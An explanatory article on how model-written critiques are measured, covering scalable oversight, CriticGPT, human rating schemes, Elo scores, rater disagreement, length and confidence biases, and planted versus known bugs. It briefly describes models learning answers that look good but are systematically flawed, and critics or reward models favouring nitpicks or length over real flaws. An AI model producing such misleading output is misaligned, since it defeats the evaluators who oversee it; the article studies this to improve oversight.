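# Measuring the quality and usefulness of model-written critiques

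## What a critique is and what makes one good

A critique is a text that points out one or more flaws in an answer. The answer can be a summary, a program, a solution to a mathematics problem or any other work that a person or a language model produces in response to a question. Language models now write many critiques themselves. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

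A critic, which may be a model or a person, reads a question and an answer to it, then writes a critique of the answer. An evaluator judges the answer and may read the critique first. Measuring critiques also requires a rater, who judges the critique itself. The evaluator and the rater have separate roles, even when one person fills both.

The main reason for training critics is that people can miss errors when they evaluate a language model's answers during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers like those that scored well. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, argue that people's ability to evaluate output correctly limits this method. If evaluators keep missing a certain kind of error, training will reward it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022),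 in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that a model may come to produce answers that look good but are systematically flawed.

Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not reliably evaluate unaided. Showing the evaluator a critique is one of the simplest of these methods and the first step of recursive reward modelling, in which models help people evaluate other models, including other assistants. This approach assumes, as Saunders and colleagues state, that checking a complaint is easier than finding it, just as confirming a bug is easier than finding one.

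### The tasks around a critique

Saunders and colleagues trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and divided the work into six tasks. In their example, the question is about the setting of a short story. The narrator describes an unusually hard-working king, who turns out in the last line to be a character in the video game Minecraft.

| Task | Given | To produce | In the Minecraft example |
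|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Question | An answer | A summary that places the story in a medieval kingdom |
| Critiqueability | Question, answer | Yes or no: does the answer contain flaws? | Yes |
| Critique | Question, answer | A critique of the answer | The summary leaves out that the setting is a video game |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | Yes |
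| Conditional refinement | Question, answer, critique | A new answer that addresses the critique | A summary that places the kingdom in Minecraft |
| Direct refinement | Question, answer | A better answer | A second attempt at the summary, made without the critique |

Critiqueability and critique are separate tasks because a model may be able to tell that an answer is poor but fail to describe the flaw. Conditional refinement (revision using a critique) needs direct refinement (revision without one) as a control. A model may improve a summary on a second attempt without a critique, so an improved summary is evidence that the critique helped only if it is also better than the direct revision.

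Papers on model-written critiques use "helpfulness" to mean different things. Saunders and colleagues call a critique helpful if it points out a legitimate shortcoming. McAleese and colleagues use the word for an overall score that also covers style and general usefulness. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for how useful the feedback is to a model that is about to revise its answer. A high helpfulness score in one paper may therefore have little to do with a high score in another.

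### A file-access function with a hole in it

One short program in McAleese and colleagues' paper shows most of what can go right and wrong in a critique. The programming task comes from a user study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). In that study, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

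The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". GPT-4's answer turns the path into an absolute path and tests whether the resulting string starts with "/safedir". If it does, the function opens the file for reading; otherwise it raises an error. This test is insecure, although it looks sensible. The path "/safedir_private/keys.txt" also starts with "/safedir", so the function will open a file it should refuse.

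CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues trained, caught this. It attached a comment to the line with the test and gave two ways to bypass the test, directories with similar names and symbolic links (file system entries that redirect to a file elsewhere). It recommended a comparison using the function `commonpath`, "or a more robust method". It also criticized the program for opening files only for reading and for printing error messages that could expose sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues judge that the critic overstated the severity of these other issues.

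The documentation of Python's `os.path`, the module that handles file paths, supports CriticGPT's main complaint. It carries a warning that finding a common prefix one character at a time is not secure, and it recommends `commonpath`, which compares whole directory names. But `commonpath` only solves the problem of similar directory names. GPT-4's program makes its paths absolute with `abspath`, which tidies the text of a path without following links, as `realpath` would. A programmer who followed only CriticGPT's specific suggestion would therefore still have the problem with links.

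### Qualities that come apart

CriticGPT's main comment is true and serious, and it sits on the right line, yet its advice falls a little short. A critique can have any of these qualities without the rest, so it pays to list them separately:

- Each claim in it is true.
- The flaws it names are serious enough to matter.
- It misses no serious flaw.
- It identifies the place where each flaw occurs.
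- The reader can understand it and act on it.

Published rubrics use slightly different criteria. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) instructs a judge model, a language model that grades critiques in place of a human rater, to score them from 1 to 10 for specificity, actionability, priority (a focus on the most important issues), faithfulness and coverage. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) says critiques of video captions should be accurate, complete and constructive. It leaves out priority, presumably because its annotators have to identify every error for the final caption to be correct.

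Some critiques are more actionable than others. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of research papers, separates explicit advice, which tells authors what to change, from implicit advice, which leaves them to infer it. In a code review, "Use `commonpath`" would be explicit advice and "This check is unsafe" would be implicit.

### Which of two critiques is better?

McAleese and colleagues pose a small puzzle. Suppose that one critique of a buggy program correctly describes a serious bug and also makes a false claim, while another makes only two minor complaints. Applied to the file-access function, the two critiques could run like this:

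- The mixed critique: The test accepts "/safedir_private/keys.txt", which lies outside the permitted directory. It also accepts "/safedir/../etc/passwd", because the function never removes the "..".
- The quibbling critique: The function opens files for reading only, so a caller who needs to write cannot use it. When opening a file fails, it prints a message and returns None instead of passing the error on.

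The claim about ".." is plausible but wrong. `abspath` collapses the ".." before the test runs, so the path becomes "/etc/passwd" and the function refuses it. This is an invented flaw, a problem the critique alleges that doesn't exist (papers often say "hallucinated bug"). Both claims in the quibbling critique are true, but neither concerns blocking access to forbidden files. They are nitpicks, which are true complaints too trivial to matter. The term "false alarm" covers both invented flaws and nitpicks.

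McAleese and colleagues call the critique that identifies the serious bug "arguably more useful". That seems right for most purposes, but the size of its advantage and the harm from the false claim both depend on what the critique is for.

### Three uses for a critique

**Informing an evaluator.** An evaluator deciding whether to accept the file-access function learns from the mixed critique that the function is insecure, which is the decisive fact, and can confirm it in a minute. The quibbling critique may do harm by leaving this out, since a trusting reader could conclude that the function is sound apart from details. The invented flaw is fairly harmless here because the function really is insecure. If the function were sound, the same false claim could lead the evaluator to reject a good answer.

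Trębacz and colleagues put the considerations for a human reader into a formula:

value of a finding = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Even a true critique can have negative value. For example, a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook may not be worth anyone's attention.

**Improving the answer.** A model or person revising an answer needs to know what to change, not just that something is wrong. A critic can get much better at judging whether answers are right without becoming much more helpful for revising them. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on about 10,000 sample critiques and tested it on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Training raised the share of cases in which the critic's verdict matched the answer key from 51.8% to 80.6%, but revised answers hardly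 improved. The model that wrote the answers got 14.4% right at the first attempt, 14.5% after revising with the untrained critic's comments and 15.0% after revising with the trained critic's.

Tang and colleagues read the critiques and found that many located an error and then offered vague suggestions or restated the problem. After further training, which rewarded the critic for correct verdicts and later for successful revisions as well, the same model reached 21.2%. The earlier critiques were therefore at least partly at fault, and the problem can't be fully explained by the model being too weak to use good advice.

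**Supplying a training signal.** A critique, or something derived from it, can help train a model. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the same feedback has different effects depending on when a system receives it. A comment on one step of a solution redirects that attempt without changing the model, whereas a judgement that one answer is better than another, once used as training data, affects all the model's later answers. The text is often reduced to a single number before training, and then even excellent advice on how to fix the problem adds nothing.

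Trębacz and colleagues found that checking answers during training and reviewing code for people require different critics. In training, they accept false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. For human readers, they accept some missed bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. They warn that using one critic for both jobs risks failing at both.

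A critic can also learn to prompt revisions without learning to judge whether answers are right. Xi and colleagues trained a small critic on school-level mathematics problems and rewarded it based only on the results of revision. When the reward depended on whether the revised answer was correct, the critic preserved right answers but corrected few wrong ones. When the reward was 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right and 0 for anything else, the critic corrected more wrong answers but kept turning right ones wrong. Under each reward, the critic's verdicts improved on either right or wrong answers and got worse on the other.

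The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, and larger critics may behave differently. Still, *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) reports a similar division for a 9-billion-parameter model that builds websites. Rewarding its critic only for telling good output from bad, or only for the improvement that followed, did worse than the full method. Which of the two single rewards did better depended on the benchmark.

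Both the arguments in a critique and its verdict can matter for training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward models that write a critique before giving a verdict. Both models in the experiment did better when they were trained to match the core arguments of human critiques as well as to reach the right verdict than when they were trained on the verdict alone.

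### Four terms for measurement

Coverage, which statisticians call recall, is the share of an answer's real flaws that the critique names. Precision is the share of a critique's claims that are correct. Suppose the file-access function has exactly four faults: the similar names, the symbolic links and the two quibbles. The mixed critique has a precision of one half and finds one of the four faults. The quibbling critique has perfect precision and finds two, so it scores higher on both measures. If only the two security holes count as real flaws, coverage becomes one half for the mixed critique and zero for the quibbling one. So coverage means very little until somebody has decided which flaws matter. Coverage and precision also tend to trade off, since a longer list of complaints is likely to catch more flaws and contain more false alarms.

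Rater agreement is how often two raters agree when they judge the same critiques separately. Saunders and colleagues report about 75% agreement for comparisons between critiques, where chance would give 50%. High agreement is reassuring, but raters can agree and still be wrong. For example, two programmers who both remember that ".." is dangerous in file paths might both accept the invented flaw in the mixed critique.

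Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Verdict matching can fall short on this because it scores a critique only by whether its final verdict of right or wrong agrees with the answer key. A critique that called the file-access function insecure solely because of the ".." would get full marks even though its reason is false. Tang and colleagues found that their critics often did reach correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning.

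Researchers have tried to measure these qualities in several ways. The simplest is to ask people how helpful a critique is. Others plant a flaw in an answer, or use an answer with a known flaw, and check whether the critic finds it; they must then count false alarms separately. Researchers can also give the critique to a model that revises the answer, and compare the result with a revision made without a critique, or they can ask a judge model to grade the critique. Some studies compare model-written critiques with those of human experts, and some test whether evaluators judge an answer more accurately after reading a critique. Benchmarks turn one or more of these procedures into a score for ranking critics, which raises the question of what the score measures. All of these procedures are harder to trust when the rater cannot check the answer.

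## Human ratings of helpfulness

The most direct way to measure whether a critique is helpful is to ask people. Saunders and colleagues used contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour. Each rater read a passage, some questions about it and a model's answer to each question, then marked 8 to 16 model-written critiques of each answer as helpful or not. Raters who found none helpful said whether a helpful critique was possible at all, and those who found some helpful said whether they had a different and better one in mind. The training and test sets contain nearly 47,000 yes/no helpfulness labels.

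A critic's score is the share of its critiques that raters marked as helpful. This share depends on the answers as well as the critic, because the critic in this study had to critique even perfect answers, and no critique of a perfect answer can be helpful. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared critics on answers in which people had found a flaw. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out answers whose flaws people had missed, where a critic could help most.

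Under the yes/no label, a critique can also count as helpful for pointing out a minor flaw. One sample in the paper is a summary of why Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, wanted a more limited view of human rights. The summary contained the phrase "foremost principals", and all five of the model's critiques were about the word "principals". The rater marked the three that proposed "principles" as helpful and the two that would have introduced a new misspelling as unhelpful. The model therefore scored 60% on this summary for finding one spelling mistake, and none of its critiques addressed whether the summary answered the question.

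To check that their critic did more than nitpick, Saunders and colleagues also had raters mark whether each critique was "clearly and unambiguously helpful". In some rounds, raters also graded severity on a four-step scale from minor to critical, with each step meant to be about twice as severe as the last. But the model that picked the best of several critiques was trained on the yes/no labels, and the researchers suspect that it favoured nitpicks over severe flaws. This would make sense, since raters are likely to mark a spelling correction as helpful.

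### Four critiques side by side

McAleese and colleagues used a more detailed form. A contractor saw a program and four critiques of it at once, with no indication of who or what had written them. In most cases the contractor also saw a description of a known bug, which somebody had either planted or caught earlier. The contractor then rated every critique from 1 to 7 on six questions:

| Question | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
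|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the bug described? | Definitely missed it | Definitely included it |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | It missed problems | It mentioned them all |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it relative to the others? | The worst | The best |

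On every question but the last, a 4 meant "I'm unsure". The scales for nitpicks and fake problems therefore measure how sure the rater is that the critique contains at least one. A critique with one obvious nitpick and a critique with six would both get a 7.

On this form, the mixed critique of the file-access function would get a 7 for catching the bug and a 7 for containing a fake problem, while the quibbling critique would get a 1 for the bug and a 7 for nitpicks. The rater weighs these against each other only in the last question. Contractors were told to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. They also wrote down their reasons, and a more experienced colleague reviewed a random sample of tasks (14% for the median contractor).

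Another option is to rate each claim separately. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to judge 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A scientist first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, the scientist rated its significance on a three-level scale, and if it was at least marginally significant, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The scientists therefore never had to rate the importance of a false criticism. The work took 469 hours. Such ratings cover only what a review contains, so they don't account for the flaws it missed.

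### From ratings to an Elo score

A strict rater may give a decent critique a 3 where a lenient one would give it a 5. If the strict rater saw more of one critic's work, that critic's average would be unfairly low. McAleese and colleagues avoid this by comparing scores only within a task. If a contractor gives two critiques of the same program a 1 and a 2 for comprehensiveness, the second wins, however strict the contractor is. They report that people are more consistent within a comparison than across separate ones.

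To summarise many such wins and losses, they compute Elo scores, a system best known from chess. Each critic gets a rating R, and the ratings are fitted so that they predict as well as possible how often one critic's critiques beat another's:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate. Solving the formula for the gap gives:

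R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

CriticGPT's critiques beat those of human contractors 62.8% of the time on programs with bugs that people had already detected. The odds are 0.628/0.372, or about 1.69. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of the odds, 0.227, by 400 gives a gap of about 91 Elo points. McAleese and colleagues report a 69% interval of 60.5% to 65.1% for the win rate, or roughly 74 to 108 points. The more usual 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

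An Elo gap restates a win rate, so it doesn't show how much better the winning critiques were. A win by 7 to 6 counts as much as a win by 7 to 1. The scores are also relative, so the best of four useless critiques still wins all its comparisons. The formula also assumes that gaps add up. If A is 91 points above B and B is 91 points above C, then A should beat C about 74% of the time. This may not hold if raters care about different things in different pairings.

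### How far raters agree

McAleese and colleagues found that two contractors rating the same critique agreed most on whether it had caught the specified bug. They agreed less on the other questions, such as whether the critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for ordinary low-rated programs from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed considerably more when the program had a planted bug and a description of it.

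The description probably helped, because it gave both contractors the same fact to check. But planted bugs were also more severe on average than naturally occurring ones, so a critique that caught one may have stood out even without the description. McAleese and colleagues also broke ties at random, which lowers the agreement figures a little by pulling them towards 50%.

Peer review of scientific papers shows similar levels of disagreement. For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues collected 24,638 evaluations of reviews written for NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. People who evaluated the same review disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers. Saunders and colleagues likewise found that agreement about critiques, at 75%, was no higher than agreement about answers. This fits poorly with the idea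 that critiques are easier to judge than the answers they criticise, though agreement measures consistency, not accuracy.

This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what matters. Two raters can accept the same list of strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. Goldberg and colleagues estimated how much people varied in turning scores on specific criteria into an overall score, and found about as much variation as in paper reviews. In *CLAIMCHECK* (2025), a dataset of weaknesses that reviewers alleged in scientific papers, experts disagreed on the more basic question of whether a complaint was right. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, they reached 77.6 on whether a complaint was about novelty, but only 18.2 on whether they agreed with it.

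A high percentage of agreement can also mislead when most critiques get the same label. In Kim and colleagues' study, a second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms:

| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It is low here because the scientists judged most criticisms to be correct. The reported figures imply that two people labelling criticisms at random, but saying "correct" as often as the scientists did, would have agreed about 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.82 for correctness.

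Both statistics describe the same ratings, but the lower one seems more informative for catching incorrect criticisms. If the first and second scientists rejected criticisms equally often, then when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time.

### What disagreement does to a reward model

McAleese and colleagues used their ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a critique, and then trained the critic to score well on it. Errors in the ratings can therefore end up in the critic.

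Suppose that one of two critiques is better, and that each rater independently has the same chance of picking it. Agreement of 75% then implies that each rater is right about 85% of the time. Agreement of 60% implies about 72%, which means that more than a quarter of the labels are wrong. Saunders and colleagues note that unlimited data would remove the noise from occasional carelessness. It would not remove a bias that raters share. If raters disagree about which flaws matter but nearly all slightly prefer longer critiques, length may be the most dependable pattern for the reward model to learn.

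There is some evidence that low agreement between raters leads to worse critics. McAleese and colleagues trained some critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified programs, which had no planted bugs and on which contractors agreed less. These critics did much worse in automated tests that used GPT-4 in place of human raters. The researchers suspect that low agreement produced a worse reward model, but they didn't isolate the cause. Many unmodified programs contain no severe bug, so comparisons of their critiques may also be less useful for training.

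### Length

Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomised trial on review length. They padded ten reviews by repeating headings and summaries, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out multiple-choice answers as text. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding substance. They then assigned 458 experienced reviewers to evaluate either an original or a padded review.

The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale. The effect was largest for coverage, at 0.83 points on a 5-point scale, although the padding covered nothing new. Padding raised the overall score less among senior reviewers, who oversee other reviewers, than among ordinary reviewers (0.39 against 0.58 points), but only 124 senior reviewers took part, so this difference could be due to chance.

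Longer critiques tend to catch more flaws, so a correlation between length and ratings is weak evidence that raters favor length itself. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compares feedback from teaching assistants with feedback from a language model. Writers of longer feedback tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.498), but there were too few writers for the result to be statistically significant.

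Length could still distort comparisons between models and people. In one part of McAleese and colleagues' training data, model-written critiques averaged about 310 tokens (words or pieces of words) and human-written ones about 126. The question about concision and the instruction to favour concise critiques counteract this bias, but they don't measure how much of it remains. Researchers could measure it by giving their own raters a few padded copies of critiques, as Goldberg and colleagues did with reviews.

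### Style and confidence

McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects raters' preferences and may make models look better than they are. Hiding the source of a critique only partly addresses this. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), the researchers rated critiques of philosophical positions without seeing the source, but often found it obvious when a language model had written one.

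A confident tone can make readers less critical. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one moral scenario each, consisting of a picture and a text, along with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the step-by-step reasoning behind it. The reasoning was sound in some cases, but in others the researchers had left out an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. They also varied the tone, using words like "might" in one version and "definitely" in another. Each worker said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

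An error was reported by 50.4% of workers with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording, and 40.5% with confident wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages seem to include workers who saw sound reasoning, so part of the drop may come from fewer false reports of errors. However, the effect was clearest for omissions, which are real errors.

The effect may not carry over to critiques of programs, which raters may read more carefully than the workers read these explanations of moral verdicts. If it does carry over, a critic could get higher ratings by using more confident wording. Researchers could rewrite all critiques in the same tone before showing them to raters, but this would remove useful information, such as a "may" that marks the critic's uncertainty.

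### Raters who judge their own critiques

When McAleese and colleagues collected training data, the contractor who had planted a bug also compared four critiques, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. Contractors typically rated their own critique higher than independent raters did, although they sometimes admitted that a model's was more helpful or more comprehensive. Hiding the source of each critique does not prevent this, because people recognise what they have just written. For their evaluation, McAleese and colleagues avoided the problem by not having contractors rate their own critiques.

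### Claims that raters cannot check

One of McAleese and colleagues' examples is a short program that encrypts and decrypts text. CriticGPT objected that the name under which the program imports its encryption library could clash with an older, insecure library, and that the program ignores a tag that would reveal tampering with the message. Both comments sound expert, but according to McAleese and colleagues, at least one of the critic's comments on this program is a hallucinated bug. A rater who doesn't know the library has little chance of telling which. Saunders and colleagues raise the same worry about summaries, where a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

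Omissions from a critique are even harder to notice. In Park and colleagues' experiment, workers reported an error in 69.0% of cases with a contradiction and 66.3% with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of cases with an omission. They also reported an error in 15.5% of cases where the reasoning was sound. Whether a critique missed any severe problem is therefore likely to be among the hardest questions on the form, since the rater may have to find the missing problem without help.

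A reference bug helps with both difficulties by showing the rater one thing the critique should contain, though other claims may remain just as hard to check. Reviewers earn credit on Kim and colleagues' question about evidence by making their claims easy to verify. Researchers can also test the raters. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos first on their own and then with an AI's scores in view. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with wrong ones, each off by at least two points, and chose only errors that an expert could detect from the video. A rater who accepts many such errors probably accepts false claims elsewhere.

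### Liking the conclusion

A critique usually supports a verdict, and raters may judge its reasoning by whether they like that verdict. In Park and colleagues' experiment, workers' agreement with the model's verdict correlated with their trust in the model at 0.82. Reporting an error correlated negatively with both agreement (−0.29) and trust (−0.45). Workers who were shown flawed reasoning but missed the flaw rated their agreement at 4.08 out of 7 on average, close to the 4.21 for sound reasoning. Those who noticed the flaw averaged 3.30.

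People who like a conclusion may not examine the argument closely, or people who spot an error may become less inclined to agree. The second explanation is quite plausible because workers answered the question about errors first. Park and colleagues say their findings don't show that agreement causes people to pay less attention.

Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews of their own papers 1.4 points lower, on the 7-point scale, when the reviews recommended rejection rather than acceptance. The analysis controlled for length and for review quality, using evaluations by people who had not written the papers, because reviews that recommend rejection might be worse on average. The gap is more than twice the effect of padding. Someone who wrote an answer is thus a poor choice to rate critiques of it, even though that person may know the answer best.

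For raters with no such stake, a study could hide the critic's verdict or ask about each reason separately. Park and colleagues suggest using disagreement between a person and a model as a signal for closer checking, but did not test this. The method would also miss errors that go unnoticed because everyone agrees with the conclusion.

### Experts, crowds and later outcomes

Expert raters may be less lenient than untrained ones. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers rating messages of emotional support gave higher average scores than trained experts on 18 of 21 components, perhaps because they credited the writer's good intentions. Critiques of programs or proofs are very different texts, so the effect may differ in size. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study fell between the two groups. They reported a median of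 five years' experience with Python, but some lacked knowledge of particular libraries when writing critiques.

Even an expert's rating is only a prediction that a critique will be useful. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) compares the qualities of feedback given to surgical trainees with what they did next. Timely feedback was the most likely to precede a change in behaviour. Encouraging and reflective feedback was associated with spoken acknowledgement but not with changed behaviour. These findings suggest that people may welcome feedback without acting on it, although a language model scored the feedback and the associations don't prove that it caused the trainees' responses.

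Goldberg and colleagues describe an older experiment at a medical journal that compared ratings of reviews with a more objective standard. The researchers wrote a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, sent it out for review and asked editors to rate the reviews. The editors' ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws each reviewer reported.

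## Planted and previously known flaws

Because the researchers at the medical journal had written the manuscript's flaws themselves, they could count how many each reviewer reported. Many studies of model-written critiques use the same idea, in six steps:

1. Obtain an answer.
2. Insert a flaw into it, or choose an answer in which somebody has already found one.
3. Describe the flaw in writing.
4. Ask the critic for a critique without telling it about the flaw.
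5. Decide whether the critique names that flaw.
6. Report the catch rate, which is the share of the flaws that the critic named.

The catch rate is a form of coverage measured against a list of flaws that the researchers drew up beforehand. Suppose a sound version of the file-access function follows links with `realpath` and compares directories with `commonpath`. Somebody replaces the comparison with `startswith` and records the flaw as "The test accepts other directories whose names begin with /safedir." The mixed critique catches this planted flaw, but the quibbling critique misses it. The mixed critique's false claim about ".." doesn't affect its catch rate.

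### Tampering

In what McAleese and colleagues call "tampering", contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. The contractor wrote an explanation of each bug, as if they had caught it in a code review, and checked that a language model critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then compared critiques of the altered program and rated whether each critique included each inserted bug. This measure, called critique-bug inclusion, was the paper's main metric for most of the project.

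The check against a critic mainly removes very easy bugs. A bug fails the check only if the critic catches it on all three attempts, so if the critic catches it with probability p on each independent attempt, it passes with probability 1 − p³. A bug caught half the time passes 87.5% of the time, and one caught nine times in ten passes 27% of the time. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the check, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both critics and the research team. Small classifiers also struggled to tell tampered programs from untouched ones, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces.

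Choosing bugs that a particular critic misses puts that critic at a disadvantage in later tests. Contractors checked much of the training data against ChatGPT and much of it against an early version of CriticGPT. If the test bugs came from a similar mixture, the comparison between the two critics could be biased in favor of either one.

Researchers can also use a fixed set of bugs to compare critics of different sizes. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues estimate, using what they call a naive extrapolation, that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the catch rate that CriticGPT reached through reinforcement learning.

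### Reasons for planting flaws

McAleese and colleagues could have trained their critic on critiques of ordinary answers alone. They give four reasons for not doing so:

- Style influences which critiques people prefer, so preferences may exaggerate how good a critic is.
- Contractors may struggle to check a critique's more obscure claims.
- Contractors may not notice important problems that a critique missed.
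- Many answers contain no severe problem, so critiques of them are less useful for training.

A planted bug guarantees that there is something to find, and raters know from its description what to look for. A collection of old bugs from human programmers would have the same advantages, but McAleese and colleagues wanted programs that resembled a language model's output.

Critics trained without planted bugs did worse on naturally occurring bugs as well as planted ones, so the benefit of planting can't come only from the test resembling the training data.

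### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

For comparison, McAleese and colleagues collected known bugs from ChatGPT's ordinary answers. Each came from a case where a contractor had given the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot, judging by contractors' critiques, which were less often comprehensive for the tampered programs.

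McAleese and colleagues found that training on planted bugs also led CriticGPT to omit many types of error that were rarer among those bugs. After reinforcement learning, its results relative to ChatGPT's were better on planted bugs than on known ones. On known bugs it could even be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, although it beat a version of ChatGPT with a more similar amount of training. A critic can therefore catch more planted bugs while getting worse at reporting other kinds of error. McAleese and colleagues could see this only because they also measured comprehensiveness on known bugs, for which they had not directly optimised the critic.

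The mix of errors also affects the scores of critics without such training. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used language models to plant errors in research papers from eight fields, including mathematical proofs. Their best system caught 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis, but only 47.3% of small changes to formulas and numbers. If nine in ten errors were experimental and the rest were small changes, this system would catch about 81% of them, compared with about 51% if the proportions were reversed.

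Nobody knows the right proportions for real papers, according to Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, a test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Litvak sampled evenly across types of error and suggests a way to estimate how common each type really is:

natural errors of a type ≈ errors of that type found in real papers / catch rate for planted errors of that type

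If reviewers usually catch half of the planted errors of one type and they find 20 natural errors of that type, there would be about 40 natural ones in total. Litvak points out that this estimate doesn't work for errors that no system catches. It also assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones of the same type, which was not true of McAleese and colleagues' bugs overall.

Planted errors can contain clues that reveal them. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) reports that some bugs GPT-4 planted for an earlier dataset included variable names or values that referred to the bug. To produce more realistic mistakes, the researchers trained a model on pairs of correct and faulty programs written by people, and had it write only the change from the correct version to the faulty one.

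A contradiction within the paper is a less obvious sign that an error was planted. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used a language model to propose find-and-replace edits to manuscripts, such as changing a number in the abstract so that it conflicted with a table. A critic can catch such an error by comparing the two passages, even if it knows little about the subject. When an author miscalculates, the same wrong number may appear throughout the paper. Some of the study's planted errors were harder to catch because nothing else in the text contradicted them, so a reviewer had to look at the figures.

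The leading models had little trouble with Litvak's first set of errors because they were so basic. Deleting text made the test harder. In one paper, Litvak removed a statistical transformation that the analysis required, and in another, the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. Seven of the 100 final errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. For one of them, Litvak removed a paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported all measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer might well ask about these, but real papers also lack such statements, so missing an omission may not always be a failure to find an error.

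Language models that plant errors may also favour the kinds of error that other language models notice. Nguyen and colleagues raise this concern about their own benchmark. They checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors at all. This suggests that most of the errors are real, but it doesn't show that they are the ones experts would care about.

### Flaws that somebody has already found

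Known flaws occur naturally, but they are a biased sample because somebody had to find them first. McAleese and colleagues suggest that this is why their known bugs were easier to spot than the planted ones. The bias depends on how people found the flaws.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 bugs from the histories of 98 public software projects. Developers pointed out half of the bugs while reviewing a proposed change and fixed them before accepting it. They noticed the other half later, and the researchers traced each of these back to the change that introduced it. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second. Bugs that human reviewers miss thus seem harder for models too, and bugs that nobody has found may be harder still.

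A model may also have seen the fix for a public bug in its training data. Yang and colleagues removed later versions from the project files and restricted internet access, but neither step removes what a model has already learned. They also tested reviewers on 800 tasks from a company's private code, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. Having seen the public fixes doesn't explain all of this drop, because the private bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project.

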